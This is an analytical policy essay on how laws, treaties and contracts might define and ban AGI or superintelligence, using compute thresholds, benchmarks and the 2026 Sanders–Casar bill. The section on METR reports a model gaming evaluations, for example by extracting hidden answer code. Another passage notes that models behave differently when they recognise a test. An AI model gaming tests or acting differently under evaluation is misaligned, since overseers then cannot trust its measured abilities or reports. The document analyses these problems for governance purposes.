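Better algorithms reduce the computation a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year, and in a little over two years an equally capable model would need less than 10^25, which is below even the EU's threshold.

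How much this matters depends on the purpose of the law. California wants to track the most advanced models, and by then a copy of today's best model would probably be well behind them. But if today's model can help someone make a biological weapon, a cheaper copy can too. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, finding that models made by smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

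Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which came out a few months earlier, yet GPT-5 was better at most difficult tasks. According to Epoch, OpenAI had found it could gain more by giving a smaller model extra training in reasoning. A legal threshold set between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs, so computation and ability were still related, but not closely enough to rank two models from the same company by computation alone.

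The EU and the three states all count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards the training total, so a developer can't stay under a threshold by moving computation from one stage of training to another. They don't count the computation used to run a finished model. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes, so a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP and a million tokens of reasoning takes 2 × 10^17. The longer reasoning may solve problems that the short answer gets wrong, but it doesn't change the model's training total.

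Distillation is another way to produce a capable model with a small training run. A developer trains a small "student" model on text generated by a larger "teacher". Training a student with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes only 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the teacher has 500 billion active parameters, generating those tokens takes another 10^25 FLOP. The EU's rules generally count the computation a developer uses to generate training data, which would put this student over the threshold. But if the student's developer bought the text from the company that owned the teacher, the developer might not know how much computation was used to generate it.

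New York's original bill covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million, the National Law Review reports. The amended law defines a frontier model simply as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment made the law simpler and easier to apply across several states, but removed the only clause written to cover distilled models.

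A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing power gets cheaper. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Many of those 200 would be expensive but ordinary products behind the frontier, and their developers would still have to write reports about catastrophic risks the products did not pose.

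### Why regulators still use it

People who defend compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training based on the finished model's capabilities, but that nobody can confidently predict those before training. They use computation instead because developers can estimate it in advance.

California's SB 53 is a good guide to what a legislature might want from a threshold. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider how early developers can tell whether the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Computing power meets all three criteria fairly well, and does better overall than benchmark scores or a company's purpose.

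The California working group's suggestion of using compute as a first filter makes most sense when mistakes are easy to correct. If the EU's threshold covers a harmless model, the developer has to make its case to the Commission. If it misses a dangerous one, the Commission can designate it later. A law that bans everything above a threshold and allows everything below it provides for neither correction. To be safe, the legislature would have to set the threshold low enough to leave a margin for improvements that compute does not measure.

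### A ban at 10^24 FLOP

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to write such a ban, as a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher and colleagues' draft of November 2025 is more detailed. It imagines a coalition led by the United States and China, with these limits on training:

| Computation | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
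| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | An advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that already existed | Prohibited |

The limit is far lower than the thresholds in current laws. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need nine times the computation the draft allows, but its developer would not have to notify the European Commission. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but the draft restricts further training because many of them are already free to download and nobody could recover every copy.

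Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because they did not expect models of that size to be dangerous with the algorithms of 2025, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. A low limit reduces the chance of missing one, but it would also prohibit a lot of harmless work.

To enforce the limit on operations, the draft would also regulate chips. It would measure computing capacity in H100s, Nvidia chips that many companies have used to train large models. Any connected group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find these groups and move them. A group of 16 H100s running at half its top speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform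 10^24. Someone with a small unmonitored group could therefore train a small model, but training one of the prohibited size would be impractical.

A company could try to stay under the chip limit by splitting a large project among many small groups of chips. The draft treats chips as one group if they are in the same place, have a fast enough connection between them, or work together on the same task. Inspectors would still have to find these groups. According to Scher and colleagues, intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. They also say the limit may have to fall to eight chips, the number Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, which would make groups over the limit even harder to find.

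### Presuming the aim from the number

The draft defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Hernández objected to this kind of definition because nobody could safely test whether a system met it. In most cases the definition does not have to be applied, because under Article II anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is assumed to be trying to create superintelligence.

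This treats crossing a compute threshold as proof of purpose. Inspectors would not need to search a company's emails to establish its aims, and a company could not defend itself by calling its model an office assistant. But the presumption would also cover a company that trained a weather model above the threshold without asking permission. Unlike the EU's presumption, it includes no procedure for the company to rebut it.

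An American criminal court would probably not accept a presumption that a developer who exceeds a computing limit intends to build superintelligence. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the jury might have thought it had to presume the defendant's intent from his actions. Congress could avoid the problem by making it a crime to exceed the limit knowingly. Prosecutors would then have to prove how much computation the developer used and that it knew it was over the limit, but not what it was trying to build.

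The draft leaves several other decisions to officials. A technical body could allow runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars. It could pause a permitted run if the model showed worrying abilities. Its director could change the limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

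### Aguirre's caps on training and use

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), who runs the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, proposed caps on the computation used to train and operate AI. He argues that the first would stop AI from becoming too powerful and the second would stop it from working too quickly. He set the caps at 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 operations a second for a running system, roughly the combined top speed of 100,000 H100s. The second cap would partly fill a gap in American and European thresholds by limiting how much computation a system could use to reason at any moment, but a slower system could still reason for longer.

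Governments would enforce the caps partly through the chips themselves. Aguirre compares the technology with the security features in phones, and notes that only a few companies make specialised AI chips. A chip that stopped working above a limit would leave less room for dispute than a statute. But chips already in use lack such features. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that reliable versions would take two to five years to develop, so their own draft relies on inspectors at first.

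Aguirre's limit on training compute is 1,000 times higher than Scher and colleagues', although both proposals are meant to prevent superintelligence. Inspectors could apply either limit with little dispute, but choosing between them is a matter of judgment because nobody has evidence that settles where the danger begins. The lower limit could needlessly forbid hundreds of useful models, while the higher one could allow training runs far beyond the point of danger.

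Besides the caps, Aguirre wants strict liability for harm caused by systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which is how he defines AGI. Developers whose systems clearly lacked one of the three would be protected from this liability. He also wants safety requirements that become stricter as the danger increases. A court or regulator would have to decide how much autonomy or generality is "high", so below the caps his proposal depends on standards.

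### Research has no FLOP count

A limit on training computation gradually loses its effect if researchers keep improving their algorithms. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, in just over four years a training run of 10^22 FLOP could produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP today. Under their draft, someone with 16 chips could complete that smaller run in a week without telling anyone. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but Scher and colleagues warn that this would eventually require monitoring ordinary people's computers, which they consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

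Progress may also come suddenly. One estimate is that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, which equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. Other approaches to AI might need much less computing power than current methods.

The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. Article VIII covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. It names four areas:

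- training methods for general-purpose AI that would "significantly" increase its abilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computing power it needs
- ways to train AI outside monitored buildings or to get round the limits on computation
- better manufacturing methods for AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

The draft does not specify how to measure whether an improvement is significant or dramatic. Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, remains legal if it does not advance general abilities. But researchers often cannot tell how widely a method will apply. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation. An official trying to stop general-purpose AI could reasonably have mistaken their work for research on one application.

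A compute threshold would also have missed "Attention Is All You Need". The paper reports that its larger model took about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train, less than 1/400 of the amount at which the draft requires a report. The compute an experiment uses is a poor guide to its importance, because a small experiment can change what every later training run achieves.

Scher and colleagues would give these decisions to the technical body's research division. It would classify restricted research as either prohibited or "controlled", meaning that governments would allow but monitor it. Researchers could ask where the boundary was, and the division could move it as the field changed. Researchers would have to keep up with the division's decisions because they could not work out what was legal from the treaty's text alone.

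Under a stricter rule, monitored training runs could use only techniques on an approved list. This reverses the approach of the drug schedules, because developers would need permission before using a new method. Inspectors could apply the rule without deciding whether a method would help produce superintelligence, though officials would have to decide that before adding it to the list.

The list would not cover a researcher who tested an idea on a few chips and published it. Article VIII also prohibits parties from teaching or publishing forbidden research, so governments would have to restrict speech directly to stop that researcher. The draft's main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it. In 1979 the U.S. government sued *The Progressive* magazine to stop it from printing an article about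 the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law violated the First Amendment.

Enforcement would also depend more on monitoring people than on monitoring machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced models. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and put auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues expect this to reveal large secret projects, but are less confident that it would reveal a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers. An investigator who found such a group would have no large training run to measure, and would have to use its work and plans to judge what it was trying to build.

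## GPT-6 Astra: can a test show that a system is AGI?

An investigator who finds a working model can test it, regardless of how little computing power its developers used or what they say they were building. Under a capability threshold, the result would decide whether the model was legal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, did extremely well on a test of progress towards AGI, but people still disagreed about whether it was AGI.

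### What people claimed about Astra

At Astra's launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the arrival of AGI, "I think it might be about this model," and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios's *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Axios reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) says he told reporters outright that Astra qualified. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a third account, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". If AGI had been illegal, his lawyers could have cited this third account to dispute a prosecution based on the first two.

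Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". According to Fortune (2026), he said that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips, after deleting an earlier post that said 300,000. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. He also complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the market research firm Forrester. However, in a post quoted by the forum user gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus said that the model looked "pretty impressive" and that several reports suggested a genuine advance, but that he wanted to see more before accepting the larger claim.

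In *Reacción a "OpenAI’s new Astra model"*, the Spanish AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras called the talk of AGI a marketing strategy to attract investors. Forrester also thought Huang's post was closer to marketing than measurement, but the title of Forrester's own piece shows that it agreed with his conclusion. A court could easily have found expert witnesses for either side.

### One model, two scores

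Brockman's best evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that Chollet and his collaborators launched in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, then plan. At the time, Fortune (2026) described the test as part of an effort to replace vague definitions of AGI with something closer to scientific measurement.

A model takes the test through a harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results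 at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a law had prohibited any model that scored above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have been illegal at every reasoning setting in the Provider Adapter and legal at every setting in the Standard harness. The choice of harness affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. The Next Web points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Many people missed this after the launch and compared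 Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored in the Standard harness. The Next Web admits that its own first report made the same mistake.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with its developer's own tools. The higher score seems more relevant to a ban, since an ability that depends on extra software is just as dangerous. But a higher score than anyone has obtained may be possible. In a third harness that let it run code, Astra wrote its own software for each game, including a maze solver and a program to predict how patrols would move.

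ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. To measure human efficiency, it had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels when run in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted on OpenAI's launch page, described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

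The result is different when efficiency is measured in money, because Astra cost more per game than the human players. The players earned about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's best run over the whole set cost almost $19,000. Astra's cost per game would match the players' pay only if the set had nearly 1,500 games, and it has far fewer.

Even so, ARC Prize wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize also expects a future AGI to solve them in the Standard harness, where Astra scored less than two-thirds. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told ACS, Australia's professional association for computing, that the test measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which is only part of intelligence.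 He doubted that there would ever be a single test for AGI.

A test like this is more useful for ruling AGI out than for confirming it. If a system can't learn simple games that most people can learn, there is good reason to think it is not AGI. A legislature could therefore exempt models that fail, but only if it could be sure their developers wanted them to pass.

### Ten abilities and a score out of 100

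Hendrycks and colleagues' *A Definition of AGI* tries to address Walsh's objection by testing ten broad abilities. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of human test results and which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Each ability counts for 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
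|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
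| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts quickly, without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Understanding speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. One test of long-term memory is whether the system can recall the name of someone it "met" the day before. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for that kind of memory, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues call its abilities "jagged".

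The paper describes tasks and gives examples rather than setting an official exam, so anyone can grade a model by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues also advise graders to reword them. But they accept that different graders may give different scores, which would be awkward in a criminal trial even though it is tolerable in research. They do not appear to have published official scores for later models, so Astra's position on their scale is unknown.

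They also acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that the underlying theory of human intelligence is stable but that its application to machines is not. Somebody still has to choose how to adapt the human tests, how much memory a system may use, and how to combine the results. The definition also leaves open whether performing well when prompted by a person is enough.

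*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) concentrates on how to combine the scores. A person with no long-term memory would struggle with most of life however good their mathematics was, so the paper argues that a severe weakness should lower the overall score by more than its share. One way to do this is with a generalised mean. If x₁ to x₁₀ are the ten scores, each written as a fraction of full marks, the overall score is:

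((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57 per cent. Lowering p gives more weight to the weakest abilities. GPT-5 scores about 49 per cent at p = 0.5, and its score approaches 0 as p does, because it scored zero for memory storage. If a law set the threshold at 50 per cent, the same answers would put GPT-5 above it when p is 1 and below it when p is 0.5 or lower.

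Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar criticism of their own total. A system with 90 points and no long-term memory would suffer from "amnesia", so they recommend reporting all ten scores. This weakness would also create a loophole in a ban. A developer could keep a system's score at 90 by leaving out long-term memory, even if the system was perfect at everything else. Customers could partly make up for the gap by feeding the system its old notes each time they used it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and doubt that they would be enough for work that takes days or weeks. As with harnesses, a regulator would have to decide whether to test the model alone or with the notes.

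Marcus is one of the paper's 33 authors. According to Forrester, he has since based his case on ten other requirements he set out in a bet about AGI, and several of them look more like requirements for superintelligence. If Forrester is right, agreeing to a scored definition in 2025 did not settle what even its own authors would accept as AGI in 2026.

### When a model cheats

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran into a different difficulty when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the test had more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

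METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or breaks the rules of a task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended on how METR handled those attempts.

| What METR did with the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
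|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

A law that banned models with a time horizon above 50 hours would allow GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual method but forbid it under either of the others. The usual method makes sense for testing whether a model can write software honestly, but it gives a lower score to a model that is good at breaking into things. A developer trying to stay under the limit might therefore benefit from its model's cheating.

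METR considered none of the three figures reliable. It still concluded, from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend in AI progress, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. Experts can often reach a sensible judgment after a measurement fails, but they could not use that judgment under a statute that names only the measurement.

METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve its post. METR says their review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A regulator would need the right to publish its findings without the company's approval.

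Models also sometimes recognise that they are taking a test and behave differently, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

### OpenAI's cyber threshold

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after it, including AI that can create a pandemic virus and AI that can attack power grids or banks. A law could target those abilities directly, much as Hernández proposed with her precursors. OpenAI already does something similar in its safety policy, and Astra was the first model to reach the policy's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

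A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Without waiting for a definite answer, OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls.

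OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

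Experts then directed Astra at a well-defended browser and operating system. When the browser opened a file that Astra had prepared, the attack escaped the browser's protective "sandbox" and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account complete control.

This is better evidence than a benchmark score, because an outsider could check it by running the attack, without first settling what intelligence is. Applying the threshold still takes judgment. The experts' published examples involve one browser and one operating system, and OpenAI had to decide that this and its other results amounted to "many" critical systems. The words "hardened" and "novel" are also open to argument.

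OpenAI made that decision itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, oversees the policy and recommends safeguards. The finding delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it also showed customers how capable the model was. The company then decided that its safeguards were good enough and released Astra two days later, limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

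OpenAI did not need any government's agreement to release Astra. The American review before release was voluntary, according to The Next Web, and the European Commission can use its powers to evaluate a model only once it is on the market. A law could keep OpenAI's threshold but give the decision to someone else. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, now before Congress, might not cover Astra, because a model can be dangerous in one field without being superintelligent.

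### The contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft had a practical reason to define AGI. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. OpenAI's website later said that the board of its nonprofit would determine when AGI existed. OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's rights by applying its own definition of AGI, which was based on "most economically valuable work".

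A 2023 agreement reportedly made the test more precise. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, the companies would treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Accountants could help apply this test, although judging what a system is "able to generate" still requires a forecast. The test has little to do with general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent, and a very intelligent system that OpenAI gave away might never qualify.

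Under an October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which the companies set well above the size of the leading systems of the time.

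The panel is not known to have made any rulings. In February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged, but on 27 April they announced new terms. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments, which are subject to a total cap, continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months later, Microsoft's licence was no longer at risk from such a statement.

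While the clause lasted, OpenAI stood to gain if AGI arrived early and Microsoft if it arrived late, so neither was a neutral judge. The panel was the best of their solutions for deciding a disputed case, but it could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. Under a ban, a developer would have every reason not to declare it, so a panel would need the power to open a case itself and to demand access to the model. Microsoft and OpenAI could also avoid the question by agreeing to end payments and licences in a particular year, whatever the technology could do by then, but a legislature that wants to stop AGI does not have that option.

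## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. He introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House a day later as H.R. 10538. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on other large AI systems, and create a cabinet department to enforce both measures. It uses a broad description of what a system can do to determine what is banned, and a numerical threshold to determine which other systems are paused.

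### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence during those three weeks. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, first defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and included any system that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. Their press release of 23 September, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defined it as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" and left out the words about modification. Both documents are summaries, and a court would apply the bill's fuller wording.

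The early wording would have banned AGI, including a system that matches people at most mental work but does not exceed them. Under the later wording, the comparison with people would not make that system illegal. "Most domains" is also harder to meet than "a broad range". Hypothetical systems show the difference most clearly, if we suppose that mental work is divided into 100 kinds.

| Invented system | Wording of 3 September | Wording of 23 September |
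|---|---|---|
| Equals people at 90 kinds of work and exceeds them at none | Illegal | Legal |
| Exceeds people at 40 kinds and is poor at the rest | Probably illegal | Legal |
| Exceeds people at 60 kinds and is poor at the rest | Illegal | Illegal |
| Would exceed people at 60 kinds after a day of further training | Illegal | Unclear |

Dean Ball's example of a benign system, which surpassed people in mathematics, coding and legal reasoning, would probably have been illegal under the early wording. Under the later wording, its status depends on how a court counts domains. Suppose a system beats people in 12 branches of science and engineering but does worse than people in eight other fields, such as teaching and negotiation. It exceeds people in 12 of 20 domains, which is a majority. If a court grouped the 12 branches into three larger fields, the same system would exceed people in only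 three of 11.

The comparison also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. An AI system might draft contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers. The Statement on Superintelligence concerned AI that could outperform "all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is a much higher standard. If "human" in the bill means an ordinary adult, the bill would ban systems that the statement's signatories did not ask to prohibit.

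A company could lawfully aim for AGI under the later wording, but it might have trouble stopping there. Developers can't predict exactly what a training run will produce, and a system that does a lawyer's work just as well in a thousandth of the time arguably already exceeds the lawyer.

### The power to destroy or disempower humanity

A system would also count as superintelligence if it could "destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government", even if it were good at nothing else. A program that could design and spread a sufficiently lethal virus might qualify even if it could not hold a conversation. The summary of 3 September had included "undermining" the government, and an aggressive prosecutor might have used that word against a program that wrote political propaganda.

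According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, the bill covers systems able to "plan and execute" humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Scher and colleagues used nearly the same words in their draft treaty. Because a system only has to be capable of the harm, the clause avoids Hernández's objection that a ban on extinction would apply too late. Her objection about testing still applies. Officials could test whether a model can break into a power station or design a dangerous virus, but somebody would then have to judge whether those abilities are enough to disempower humanity. Scher and colleagues mostly avoided that judgment by presuming a project's aim from the amount of computation. Sanders and Casar mention no such presumption in their summaries.

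### Systems that could lead to superintelligence

The bill also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard describes this part as a restriction on systems that could help create superintelligence.

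Hernández had wanted a law like this and had also listed deception as a precursor, but she wanted precise thresholds, which these descriptions lack. A chatbot told to play a character with a secret will try to deceive the people it talks to. If this role-play counts as deception, the bill would ban many of the language models now on sale. If the bill covers only deception that nobody asked for, testers would still have to decide how much of it triggers the ban.

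"Uplift" also needs a baseline. A model might help a novice but give a trained chemist no new information, and it might help the novice no more than a good textbook would. Depending on how officials answered such questions, the ban on precursors could affect far more companies than the ban on superintelligence, because it could apply to models that already exist.

### The pause at 10^25 operations

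The Standard reports that the House bill generally defines an "advanced AI system" as one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. The EU uses the same threshold, while the one in California, New York and Illinois is ten times higher. The bill would bar developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning such systems, and from deploying unreleased ones, until the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025, so the pause would affect all the leading companies.

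At first, officials would rely mostly on the compute threshold. An inspector could stop a training run of 10^26 operations without deciding whether it would produce superintelligence. Once the pause ended, developers of systems above the threshold would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. Officials could then use the vaguer definitions to decide which plans to refuse, much as merger regulators use size thresholds to identify deals for review and a less precise legal standard to decide which to challenge.

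A developer below the threshold would not need approval, but the ban on superintelligence would still apply to it. A small group that found a much more efficient way to train AI would have to judge for itself whether its work was legal.

It is clear when the pause would begin but rather vague when it would end, because it would last until the department is staffed, and government departments seldom fill every post. Even a president who dislikes the bill would have a reason to staff the department, since the pause would continue until then.

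The secretary of the department would adjust the threshold each year. If algorithms improve at the pace Scher and colleagues estimate, the secretary would have to cut it by two-thirds every year to keep up. A secretary who thought the law too strict could presumably raise it instead. Presidents choose cabinet secretaries, and President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

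### What the department could do, and to whom

The Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their existence, with advice from a board of experts. Companies would need its authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Officials would need to know where every copy of a superintelligence was to be sure of destroying it.

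The ban covers developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence. People who recklessly break certain provisions could face a fine and up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide says these penalties would apply to certain company decision-makers and "unaffiliated individuals", so an engineer who follows instructions may not face them. Others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years.

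A company could lose its authorisation, its intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation. It could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution and loss of its charter. Dissolution, like a fine, can't cost shareholders more than the company is worth, so prison is probably the stronger deterrent.

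Recklessness is easier to prove than purpose, and executives' public warnings would help a prosecutor prove it. In November, Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of self-improving AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. An executive who had written that could hardly claim he never saw the risk. The bill might therefore discourage such warnings.

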